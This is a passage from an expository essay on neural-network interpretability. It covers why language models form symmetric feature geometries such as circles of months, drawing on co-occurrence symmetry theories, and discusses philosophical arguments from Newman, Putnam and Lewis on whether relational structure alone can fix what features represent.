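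Training runs that share only an objective can still all make the same mistake. Suppose a network represents sentiment along (1, 0) and topic along (0, 1), and in the training text both are always present with equal strength. Every activation lies along (0.71, 0.71). A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct all of them perfectly with that one direction, and the objective favors this because one active feature is sparser than two. A hundred runs could all learn a feature that merges sentiment and topic. This is why Nelson and colleagues' theorem requires that no two features always occur together.

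Texts in which sentiment changes while topic stays the same would reveal the merger, but further runs on the same text would not. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

Even if a method separated the sentiment and topic directions, it would still not show which was which, because the strongest guarantees for latent factors hold only up to order and scale.

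## Why do trained networks develop symmetric features that nobody specified?

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can find different individual directions, but some larger shapes recur across language models. The months of the year lie on a circle in calendar order, and historical years lie along a curve. No training objective specifies these shapes, so they must come from the text or the learning process, and their origin affects what they could mean.

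### Circles, curves and maps

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circles by clustering sparse autoencoder directions with high cosine similarity and examining the activations reconstructed from each cluster alone. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle. The days and months also formed circles in the later model Mistral 7B.

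No single direction in such a cluster represents the month, because a position on a circle needs two coordinates. A plane could also hold two unrelated features, one along each axis. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no choice of axes splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A circle meets this definition because its coordinates depend on each other. For example, a month at the far right of the circle must have a vertical coordinate near zero.

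Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations for the place names. For the largest Llama 2 model, the probes reached an R² of 0.91 on places around the world and 0.36 on places within New York City. Similar probes predicted the year a historical figure died, with an R² of 0.84. More flexible probes did little better.

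A probe can also supply a map that the network lacks. If the network had only a separate activation direction for each country, the probe could learn each country's coordinates from the training examples and attach them to the right activation direction. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. The probe put a missing country's places in roughly the right direction from the other countries, but not at the right coordinates. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe memorises how to convert it into human coordinates. A hierarchy of regional features that ignored national borders could also produce this result.

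### Four seasons on a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive all these shapes from how often words appear near each other. They start with word embedding models, which learn one vector for each word from these counts alone. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which i and j appear close together. If words were scattered at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The co-occurrence score

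Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

is then zero. Two words that appear together three times as often as chance have a score of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Training an embedding model makes the inner product of two words' vectors approximate their score, as closely as the number of dimensions allows.

The key assumption is translation symmetry, which means that the score of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and February score the same as July and August. The four seasons make a small example. Suppose each season scores 4 with itself, 2 with its neighbours and 1 with the opposite season. (Real scores lie between −2 and 2, but whole numbers keep the arithmetic simple.)

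| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each row of the matrix is the row above it, shifted one place to the right. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, called its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of any matrix of this kind are waves.

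| Pattern over winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue |
| --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 9 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 3 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 |

For example, multiplying winter's row by the second pattern gives 4 − 1 = 3, which is 3 times winter's entry in that pattern.

The embedding has one coordinate for each pattern. A season's coordinate is its entry in the pattern, after the pattern is scaled to length 1, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. The constant pattern gives every season 1.5, so it doesn't distinguish them. The two patterns with eigenvalue 3 put winter at (1.22, 0), spring at (0, 1.22), summer at (−1.22, 0) and autumn at (0, −1.22). These points lie on a circle in calendar order. The alternating pattern then raises winter and summer by 0.5 and lowers spring and autumn by 0.5, which bends the circle into a saddle. The inner products of the seasons'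 four coordinates reproduce the original scores. For winter and spring, the inner product is 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.

The exact scores matter little. If they are a, b and c instead of 4, 2 and 1, the pair of patterns that form the circle has eigenvalue a − c and the alternating pattern has a − 2b + c, so the circle is stronger whenever neighbouring seasons score higher than opposite ones (b > c).

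Twelve months allow more waves, which go around the year once, twice and so on. The scores for months fall off roughly exponentially with distance, so the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The first two coordinates after the constant one therefore form a circle, and faster waves add the saddle shape that researchers had nicknamed a Pringle.

Years do not wrap around, so 1700 and 2020 are not neighbours. Karkada and colleagues derive the waves for this case too, which trace an open curve with ripples. Their theory also explains why linear probes work. A probe can approximate a date or a latitude by adding up a modest number of the embedding's waves, just as a Fourier series builds a straight line from waves.

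### Tests on real text

The team computed embeddings for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, about 2.7 billion words of text. The months formed a circle and the years an open curve, as predicted, and the strongest patterns across the 48 contiguous US states varied slowly over the map. The language model Gemma 2 2B had similar shapes for all three. EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns whole texts into vectors, was tested only on the states and had similar shapes there too. The theory predicts the absolute size of the waves less accurately, because its simplest version assumes that the score matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and the real one has many.

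The shapes are distorted where the text departs from the symmetry. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that the statistics for those years differ from the rest. "May" is out of place on the circle of months because it is also a verb. In Gemma, when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, its representation moves back towards its place over successive layers. These deviations are good evidence that the geometry follows the statistics of the text, since the calendar alone would not explain them.

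### A circle without the month pairs

If the circle comes from how often months appear together, removing that information should destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues summarise their test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in the experiment they set every score between two months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance, and kept the months' scores with all other words. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months on a circle in the right order. The inner products of the month vectors also came close to the scores they had deleted.

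Their explanation is that the time of year affects many words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In the season example, suppose four words such as "ski" and "beach" each peak in a different season, and their scores with the seasons follow the same pattern as the seasons' scores with each other. Winter's scores with these words are (4, 2, 1, 2), spring's are (2, 4, 2, 1) and summer's are (1, 2, 4, 2). The inner product of winter's list with spring's is 20, and with summer's it is 16. The lists therefore still reflect the order of the seasons, even if every score between two seasons is zero.

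The general model treats the time of year t as a latent variable, or hidden factor, behind the word counts. Each word i has a time tᵢ at which it is most common:

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

Here g peaks at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once t is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K depends only on the time between the two words' peaks. Translation symmetry, which the first theory assumed, now follows from the influence of the season. The model also explains the robustness. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the experiment changed only 12 × 12 = 144 entries.

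To test this, the researchers made embeddings from just the months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the scores between months still at zero. The months came out in the right order, but not when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. The researchers had picked the seasonal words for how well they matched the month embeddings, so their success is unsurprising. But adding randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly, which supports the idea that the information is spread over much of the vocabulary.

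### Chords and stars

Circles are one case of a general rule. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, prove that if co-occurrence scores are invariant under a group, the embeddings consist of that group's harmonics, the basic patterns that combine to form every other pattern on the group. For months, the harmonics are the waves around the year.

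Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposition moves every note of a chord by the same interval, and inversion turns major chords into minor ones and back. These operations form a group that can turn any of the 24 chords into any other. When the scores were forced to respect this symmetry, they still matched the original scores with an R² of 0.82, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. The strongest pattern in the embeddings was the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to organise keys.

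Once the scores have the symmetry, the theorem nearly guarantees that the embeddings form a circle. A small transformer trained on chord sequences had the same circle, which is more informative. The theory does not strictly apply to transformers, and the researchers fitted the details of their prediction to the transformer's own activations.

Language models also represent stars and constellations on a sphere, arranged by their positions in the sky. Storan and colleagues predicted that the activations would contain further harmonics of the sphere, and found them in the predicted order in five of seven models. They then looked for the source of this structure in text. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, co-occurrence had almost no correlation with the stars' positions (0.01), mostly because words that name stars and constellations usually have other meanings there. In four stargazing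 guides totaling 131,000 words, the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.45. The researchers had chosen these guides from 24 astronomy books because they showed such a correlation, so the result shows only that some text about stars has the symmetry. The theory does not address the many families of words whose statistics have no evident symmetry.

### Networks trained to ignore a transformation

Symmetry can also come from the task. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that if certain kinds of network are invariant to a finite group, their weights must be harmonics of that group, up to a linear transformation. These networks acquire the symmetry in training, whereas designers build it into equivariant layers.

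A unit with four inputs arranged in a ring shows how the proof works. Its weights are complex numbers, and its output is

|w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃|²

Shifting the inputs one place around the ring has the same effect as shifting the weights one place the other way. So if the unit is invariant to shifts, the shifted weights must compute the same function as the original ones. For this kind of unit, two sets of weights that compute the same function can differ only by an overall factor z of size 1, so each weight is z times the one before it. Four steps lead back to the first weight, so z⁴ = 1 and z must be 1, −1, i or −i.

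The solution z = 1 gives constant weights, and z = −1 gives alternating ones. The solution z = i gives (1, i, −1, −i), whose real and imaginary parts are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). These two patterns put the seasons on a circle. With z = i, the unit's output is (x₀ − x₂)² + (x₁ − x₃)², which stays the same when the inputs shift.

If the weights of different units are also orthogonal, the network contains every harmonic, which is enough to work out the group's full multiplication table. Marchetti and colleagues trained small networks to respond the same way to pairs of inputs that differed by an unknown group element. From the trained networks, the researchers recovered the correct tables for groups of six and eight elements, usually even when the data was quite noisy. To compare a recovered table with the true one, they had to try every renumbering of the elements, because a group's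 elements have no natural order.

The theorem explains less about ordinary language models. It requires complex-valued weights, and nobody knows whether it extends to attention layers. Trained networks also often learn waves confined to a small patch of the input, while the theorem predicts waves that cover all of it.

### Matching arrangements in distant subjects

The relations so far have been between words in one family. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, asked whether two families of words that look unrelated can share an arrangement. They compared 18 words and phrases for states of water, such as "icy water" and "steam", with temperatures in degrees.

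For each concept, the researchers averaged a model's activations on texts about it and subtracted the average on other texts. The difference between two such vectors is a "move". For example, the move from icy water to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. The researchers compared the word moves with the temperature moves by representational similarity analysis, using moves in place of single activation vectors. In a small Gemma model the correlation was 0.62, while shuffling the pairs of words and temperatures gave 0.31 on average. The shuffled average is above zero because two moves that share an endpoint resemble each other however the words and temperatures are paired.

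Corresponding moves in the two families pointed in almost perpendicular directions (mean cosine similarity 0.07), so the model has no single "warmer" direction that covers both. The families share a pattern of relations instead. The team found similar agreement for three metaphors, such as argument as war, using only texts in which the words had their literal meaning. The result for ideas as food was fragile, and lost significance at one layer when the team dropped a single poorly measured pair. Only two of ten comparisons between professions, such as doctors and lawyers, beat chance.

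Cowley and colleagues suspect that matching arrangements make it easy for a network to compare distant subjects, but they did not test whether it makes such comparisons. The latent-variable model allows a simpler explanation. If warmth affects which words appear near "steam" and near "100 °C", both families could inherit its pattern even if the network has no use for the match. The researchers also chose in advance which water word to pair with which temperature. Their test shows that this pairing fits better than random ones, but another might fit better still.

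### Roles that a researcher proposes

Word order affects meaning, but co-occurrence doesn't capture it. If a sentence's vector were the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would be identical. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* tests whether networks solve this problem by binding each word, called a filler, to a role such as subject or object. Suppose cats are 1, dogs are 2, the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Multiplying each filler by its role and adding the results gives (1, 2) for cats chasing dogs and (2, 1) for dogs chasing cats.

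The method, called DISCOVER, fits a formula of this kind to a network's activations:

E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for a filler and its role, ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and W and b stretch and shift the result. The researchers then replace the network's activations with E and count how often the rest of the network still produces exactly the right output.

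The first test of DISCOVER used ten small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, and compared five proposals for the roles. Numbering the letters from both ends gave at least 99.98% accuracy in every network. Numbering from the right did nearly as well, but numbering from the left did poorly. A scheme that based each letter's role on its neighbours did worse than numbering from both ends, even though it had 729 roles rather than 21. So the method's success depends on more than having many adjustable numbers. Formulas of the same kind also closely approximated activations in seven language models.

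However, the researcher has to supply the role scheme, and a good fit does not establish that the network uses it. A network that numbered letters only from the left would fit the two-ended scheme perfectly, because that scheme includes the left-hand numbers and the formula need not use the rest. The researchers accept this because they aimed to show that some scheme of fillers and roles fits. An earlier version of the method learned its own roles, but they chose the supervised one to avoid the difficulties of unsupervised feature discovery.

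### One shape, several readings

The circle of months is stronger evidence about the symmetry of the calendar as text describes it than about what the model represents, because different representations could have the same shape.

A circle of days might represent time continuously, so that Monday evening lies between Monday and Tuesday, or it might hold seven separate categories arranged in a ring. Engels and colleagues found support for the continuous reading, since phrases about earlier or later times of day shifted a day's position towards its neighbours. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found much stronger evidence for separate categories. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, compared with gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. Pushing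 the activations halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train, though pushing them in a direction outside the circle changed it by an hour or two. In ordinary web text, days clustered around the seven positions, with empty space between them.

Finding the circle also doesn't establish how the model uses it. Engels and colleagues concluded that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to work out questions such as which month comes six months after August. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B has the circle but instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant activations from the month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month.

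Even if we knew that the circle represents the time of year, its symmetry would not determine which point is January, just as symmetry did not determine which point on the circle of hues is red.

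## Can the relations among features alone show what they stand for?

Most collections of concepts are less regular than the months of the year. Cats are more like dogs than like airplanes, and in a large collection each concept may have its own pattern of similarities to the rest. A researcher could then try to match features with things in the world by comparing their patterns of similarity, as the observer did with the dots at 0, 1 and 3. Philosophers have argued for almost a century that a match like this can show very little about what the features stand for.

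### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell claimed in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the parts of the world that nobody perceives. On his view, our knowledge of them resembles what a blind man learns from a description of a picture. The mathematician Newman objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that knowing only structure means knowing almost nothing.

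Two collections have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that a relation holds between members of the first exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. A drawing with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other has the same structure as the group, although dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance.

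His argument has three steps:

1. If we know only structure, all we can say about the unperceived world is that some relation gives it a certain structure W.
2. For any collection with the right number of members, some relation gives it the structure W.
3. So our knowledge of the unperceived world tells us only how many things it contains.

The second step is easy to prove because Russell counted any set of pairs as a relation. Given a drawing with four dots, we can place any four objects on the dots, one on each, in any order. The set of pairs of objects joined by a line is then a relation, and it gives the objects the structure of the drawing.

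The same goes for a network's features. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern W among some features and concludes that they stand for things in the world that have the pattern W. Unless the researcher also specifies which relation among those things must have the pattern, any set of things with enough members will fit that conclusion.

### Does an irregular structure help?

One reply is to require a structure whose only automorphism is the trivial one, since such a structure can match another in only one way. Newman describes four people in a ring, each of whom knows only their two neighbours. This ring has eight automorphisms (four rotations, each with or without a reflection), so 8 of the 24 ways to place the people on a drawing of the ring are correct. If the relation is instead "older than" and no two people are the same age, the drawing becomes a chain of arrows from oldest to youngest,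 and only one placement is correct.

But a chain of four dots also fits the people's order by height and their alphabetical order by name. Each order fits the chain in only one way, but different orders may put different people on the first dot. Four people have 24 possible orders, and each can be written as a list of pairs. If any relation will do, all 24 placements are correct again.

So irregularity removes the ambiguity caused by symmetry, as it did for the dots at 0, 1 and 3, but it can't show which relation the drawing depicts.

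### Putnam's permutation argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam extended this kind of worry to language as a whole in *Models and Reality* (1980). He starts from a theorem of logic due to Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem. Set theory proves that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, yet the theorem implies that if the standard axioms of set theory have any interpretation, they have one with only as many objects as there are whole numbers. Putnam showed that an unintended interpretation of this sort can also agree with every physical measurement anyone could make.

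A simpler version of the argument uses a permutation, which is a reshuffling of objects. Its premises are these:

1. Only two things could fix what our words refer to. The sentences we accept must come out true, and they must agree with what we observe.
2. If one interpretation of our words meets both conditions, so do many others.
3. Any further condition we state is just another sentence, and the other interpretations can make it true as well.

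If all three are correct, nothing fixes what our words refer to.

To see why the second premise holds, imagine a world that contains only a cat called Nana, a mat and a cherry. Nana is on the mat. Now change the meaning of every word by replacing the cat with the cherry, the cherry with the mat and the mat with the cat.

| Word | Ordinary interpretation | Reshuffled interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
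| "Nana" | the cat | the cherry |
| "the mat" | the mat | the cat |
| "is a cat" | true of the cat | true of the cherry |
| "is red" | true of the cherry | true of the mat |
| "is on" | relates the cat to the mat | relates the cherry to the cat |

"Nana is a cat" and "Nana is on the mat" are true under both interpretations, and "Nana is red" is false under both. In general, let π be the reshuffling. A name that referred to the object a now refers to π(a), and a predicate that was true of the objects in a set F is now true of π(x) for every x in F. Since a is in F exactly when π(a) is in the new set, every sentence keeps its truth value. This works even if the world has no symmetry, because the reshuffling applies to relations as well as objects.

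PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* notes that Putnam did not accept that reference is this indeterminate. He thought such indeterminacy was an absurd consequence of metaphysical realism, which holds that even an ideal theory that fits all possible evidence might be false. The argument bears on language models because people train and test them on sentences. Asking a model a million questions shows which sentences it will produce, but the reshuffled interpretation makes exactly the same sentences true as the original interpretation does.

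In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) credits Newman with anticipating the argument, but rejects the premise that a further condition is just another sentence to be interpreted. Suppose the condition is that "Nana" must refer to whatever causes people to use the name. Putnam would reply that the meaning of "causes" can be reshuffled too. But Lewis's condition requires the interpretation to fit the actual causes, and the cat causes people to say "Nana" whatever anyone means by "causes". Lewis admits that a sceptic can always ask what fixes the meaning of the words in the latest answer, so the other side can never win the debate, though its answer may still be correct.

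This distinction is sound, so the permutation argument succeeds only if nothing besides our sentences and observations constrains reference. It leaves open what the additional constraint is.

### Restricting the relations to natural ones

Lewis proposes that some groupings of things are more natural than others. Silver things belong together better than metal things do, and metal things better than green things. "Grue" things, which are green if observed before a certain date and otherwise blue, are less natural still. An interpretation is better if it makes more of what we say true and if it assigns more natural meanings. The reshuffled meaning of "is on" is unnatural, because the cherry is not related to the cat in any way that resembles being on something.

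The proposal would also answer Newman if the world's structure could come only from natural relations. Newman had considered a similar restriction, under which only "real" relations count and a mere list of pairs does not. He replied that if we know one structure of the world, we can use it to name things. If we name four events a, α, β and γ, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" joins a to the other three. This relation is real but trivial, and we can produce any structure we like in similar ways. We would therefore have to count only "important" relations. Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when all we know about them is which things they join, and he thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic quality of the world.

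Lewis accepts something close to what Newman found absurd. He thinks some ways of sorting things into kinds are objectively better than others, whether or not we know which. In *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen (1997) calls this position "anti-nominalism".

Even if Lewis is right about the world, naturalness is not enough to settle what features stand for. "Older than" and "taller than" are both natural relations, so the four people on the chain can still be placed in two ways. Lewis grants that undetached parts of rabbits are only a little less eligible than rabbits to be what "rabbit" refers to. A preference for natural contents could also favour the wrong answer. It would count against the accurate description of the feature that responded to country names in Supreme Court citations, because that category is very unnatural.

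### Matching images with words

Researchers who compare two neural networks avoid the problem of arbitrary relations by fixing the relation in advance. They usually choose the similarity between activation vectors, which they can measure in both networks. They can then test whether the two networks' patterns of similarity match, and may find that they don't.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, asked whether a computer could pair categories of images with their names using only these similarities. For each category they averaged a vision model's vectors over many images, and a language model's vectors over several phrases. They then computed the similarity of every pair of categories in each model, which gives two tables, X and Y. The task is to find the pairing π that minimises

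Σᵢⱼ l(Xᵢⱼ, Y_π(i)π(j))

where l measures how much two similarities differ. This is a quadratic assignment problem. It is called quadratic because each term depends on two choices at once, so the cost of pairing the cat images with "dog" depends on where the dog images go.

Suppose the vision model gives a similarity of 0.8 to cats and dogs, 0.2 to cats and airplanes, and 0.1 to dogs and airplanes. The language model gives the corresponding words similarities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The squared differences for the correct pairing add up to 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03. Swapping "cat" and "dog" gives 0.01 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.05. The four pairings that give the airplane images the wrong word have totals between 0.51 and 0.73. The airplane is easy to identify, but a small error in one similarity could make the pairing that swaps cat and dog fit better.

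Ten categories allow 3,628,800 pairings, few enough to check them all. The team tried more than 30 vision models and 27 language models, and most of the combinations they reported beat the 10% expected by chance. The best vision model, DINOv2, reached 80% on one set of ten categories and 100% on another. DINOv2 learned from images alone, so nobody had taught it the names. Another vision model, CLIP, learned from images with captions, so its success is less surprising.

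Pairings that were only close to the best were not accurate enough. In one ten-category test, a standard method's pairings scored 0.55 on average, against 0.32 for the best possible pairing (lower is better), and it got only 38% of the names right. A method that always found the best pairing got every name right. Finding the best pairing becomes very hard as the number of categories grows, because the problem is NP-hard in general. The team's solver could prove that its answer was the best for problems of up to 40 categories.

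For larger problems, they chose subsets of two 100-category datasets by looking for categories on which the two models agreed under the true pairing. Many subsets of fewer than 40 categories matched accurately. This shows that such subsets exist, but someone without the true pairing could not have found them this way.

A more realistic test left out the image labels. A standard algorithm sorted the images into clusters, and the solver then paired the clusters with ten category names. The best combination of models labelled 51.1% of images correctly, and the others labelled between 27% and 45% correctly. These results are far above chance, but the experimenters had supplied the ten correct names, which a researcher studying an unknown feature would not have.

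Schnaus and colleagues identify three limits. Some concepts, such as "freedom of speech", may appear in only one of the two models. Symmetries can make several pairings equally good. The running time of their method grows with the fifth power of the number of categories, so it takes about 32 times as long with twice as many categories. They also found that agreement between vision and language models fell steadily as they shuffled more of the true pairs, even in networks with random weights. Some of the agreement must therefore come from the inputs and the architecture rather than from learning.

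### Identifying output units from their connections

Two networks that learned the same task should be easier to match. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) trained thousands of small networks to classify handwritten digits. Each network had ten output units, one per digit. He then shuffled the units and asked whether he could identify each unit's digit from its connections alone.

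Every output unit has 50 incoming weights. Lässig computed the cosine similarity between the weights of each pair of units, giving a 10-by-10 table, and tried every order of the units to find the one that best fitted a reference table. For networks trained with dropout, which switches off some hidden units at random during training (here 20%), the method identified every output unit correctly. For networks with standard training it identified 38%, compared with 10% by chance, even though the two kinds of network classified digits about equally well. Lässig suggests that dropout makes units for similar digits rely on similar inputs, which would give each digit a more distinctive position.

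Lässig made the reference table by averaging the tables of five other networks whose digit order he knew. He also trained a separate decoder on 800 labelled networks, which reached 75% for dropout and 25% for standard training. In both cases, people supplied the information about which pattern goes with which digit. If someone had consistently swapped the labels "3" and "8" in the reference, the method would have returned the swapped names with the same confidence.

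Relations did carry information. With only two output units, the method did no better than guessing, because the single similarity between them is the same in both directions. Its advantage over guessing grew with each added unit. A decoder given only one unit's similarities to the others did much worse than one given the whole table. References from networks with different hidden layers also worked well.

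Lässig wants to measure how ambiguous a representation is, and proposes the uncertainty about its interpretation I that remains once we know the representation R:

ambiguity = H(I | R)

Ten equally likely digits have an uncertainty of 3.3 bits. Perfect identification reduces it to zero, while 38% accuracy guarantees only that at most about 2.9 bits remain. But Lässig acknowledges that the experiments measure H(I | R, C), where C is the context, such as knowing that the network classifies handwritten digits. He argues that this limit is a practical one, since a decoder could tell networks trained on digits from networks trained on pictures of clothing with 99.8% accuracy after dropout training. That decoder also needed labelled examples of both, so inferring the context still requires a reference for which somebody already knew the answers.

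In another experiment, a decoder predicted how far each input unit's pixel was from the centre of the image, with an R² of up to 0.844. This distance is the same in a picture and its mirror image, so predicting it does not require distinguishing left from right.

### Do all good models converge on reality?

Matching would be much more significant if every capable network were approaching the same structure, that of the world itself. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They compared the activations of many models and found that larger and better ones were more alike, even when some were trained on images and others on text. They expected this because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better able to find those representations, and deep networks tend toward simple solutions.

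They also had a mathematical argument, which Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, explain. Suppose the world consists of events, and that each kind of data records them without losing anything. Certain training methods push the inner product of two vectors towards the pointwise mutual information of what they represent:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

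If dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leashes in 5% and both in 4%, they occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 8. The PMI would be the same in photographs and in descriptions of those scenes. With unlimited data and large enough networks, an image model and a text model would then learn the same inner products, and their vectors would differ only by a rotation. This is a good explanation of why separately trained models should agree. The circle of months has a similar origin.

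The assumption that data record events without loss is a strong one. A photograph does not show what is behind the camera, and Ramidi and Scharp point out that a lot of writing does not record observations. They also note that there can be agreement about things that don't exist. Dragons aren't real, but the English word "dragon" has much the same neighbours as its Portuguese counterpart, such as "serpent" and "monster".

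Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that agreement between models cannot determine what any of them represents. The choice between "face" and "face or face-like object" is an example of what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem, and adding a second model does not solve it. If two models respond to a badly lit horse exactly as they do to a dog, both could represent "dog" or both could represent "dog or badly lit horse", and their similarity tables would agree either way.

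It is also unclear how much models agree. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that the number of accidental correlations grows as models get larger. After they corrected for this, much of the reported agreement disappeared. The agreement that remained was mostly local, and they called their revised view "Aristotelian". Models may share limited structures that are useful for their tasks without sharing an overall picture.

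Local agreement is less useful for matching. Suppose two models agree only that cats are near dogs and that cars are near trucks. We could swap the two animals, swap the two vehicles, or exchange the animals with the vehicles, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pairings of their features fit. Only similarities between the groups, or differences in their internal structure, could rule out some of these pairings.

The weaker hypothesis that models learn similar statistics because similar processes produced their data survives most of this criticism. Landau and Keren accept this as a possible reading and object only to the further inference from shared statistics to the structure of reality.

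### Does shared geometry ground words?

Ramidi and Scharp defend a claim close to the weaker version, that models of different languages and kinds of data share a common structure. They call this the Representational Alignment Hypothesis, and it leaves open whether the structure is growing, accurate or fundamental. The support for it is uneven. Researchers have aligned English and Spanish word vectors without a dictionary, and the results match or beat those of methods that use a dictionary. But the similarities between a language model's word vectors had a correlation of only about 0.09 with the similarities in recordings of brain activity. Ramidi and Scharp also warn that the methods for making vectors may impose some of the common structure.

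They think the hypothesis could help solve the symbol grounding problem, which is to explain how symbols get their meanings. People use the words "mountain" and "trail" together because they encounter mountains and trails together. Patterns in the world therefore cause the patterns in text, photographs and sound recordings. On this account, a language model's words are meaningful because they occur together in the right patterns and those patterns have the right causes.

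This proposal is much better than geometry alone because it names the relation that matters. Newman similarly thought Russell could keep his theory only by admitting that we directly understand one relation, which Newman called causal proximity, and that we know the structure of the world with respect to it. But if the causes have to be of the right kind, geometry accounts for only part of meaning. Two collections could have the same geometry by accident, and on Ramidi and Scharp's own account this would not be enough for meaning.

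Ramidi and Scharp also assume that some reference is already known when they reply to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In it, an intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages perfectly. It has never encountered a coconut, so when one islander describes how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus does not understand. Ramidi and Scharp reply that an octopus with a camera could learn vectors for images, find the transformation that aligns them with the vectors for words, and so work out what the words refer to. They say explicitly that it would need to know what one set of vectors refers to. The alignment can carry reference from images to words, but it cannot establish what the images refer to.

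### Are a model's words anchors?

A language model's inputs and outputs seem to anchor the interpretation of its features, because they are tokens from a known list. A researcher knows that the token "cat" went in and the token "purrs" came out. If a feature is active on "cat" and not on "cherry", an interpretation that swapped the two words would be wrong.

Lewis describes how known words can give meaning to new ones. If a detective says that Jack the Ripper did certain things, the name comes to refer to whoever did them. One description can also give several new names their referents. If Jack did one thing, Jill did another, and the two are related in a certain way, the whole description may pick out one couple. Similarly, a researcher might identify a group of features by how they respond to known words, affect known outputs and relate to one another.

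A few anchors can make relations much more informative. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation of how children learn words, in which a program had to match two new words to two new images by comparing their similarities to words and images whose links it already knew. The program was right about 80% of the time with about 21 known links and about 90% of the time with 83, compared with 50% by guessing. Which links are known also matters, as in the addition problem, where one label did not rule out a swap.

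This anchors features to words, but the permutation argument was about what the words refer to. Lewis makes the same point about his detective. Description explains how new terms get their reference from words that already have it, which leaves the question of how those words got theirs. A researcher who labels a feature "cat" can reasonably ignore this question, because if nothing fixed what English words refer to, the label would be no more definite than the feature, and every other label in science would be indefinite too.

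It is harder to say whether the word "cat" also refers to cats for the model. Lewis describes a brain in a vat whose experiences all come from a computer program. If reference depends on causes, the brain's word "Vienna" refers to the part of the program that produces its "Vienna" experiences, not to the city, because the brain has never had any contact with the city. By the same reasoning, when a model has learned only from text, its state for "cat" might represent a pattern in text.

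The analogy is imperfect, because the brain is cut off from Vienna, while people who had seen cats wrote much of the model's text. But the causal chain from cats through people to text has many links, and causation alone doesn't determine which link the state represents. Landau and Keren raise this problem for vision, where a dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina all help to cause the same brain activity. A causal chain also isn't enough for meaning. A photocopier that copies a page about cats is at the end of such a chain, but nobody thinks its internal states represent cats. If a language model's states do, the reason must have something to do with how the model uses them.

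## Can logical consistency single out the feature for truth?

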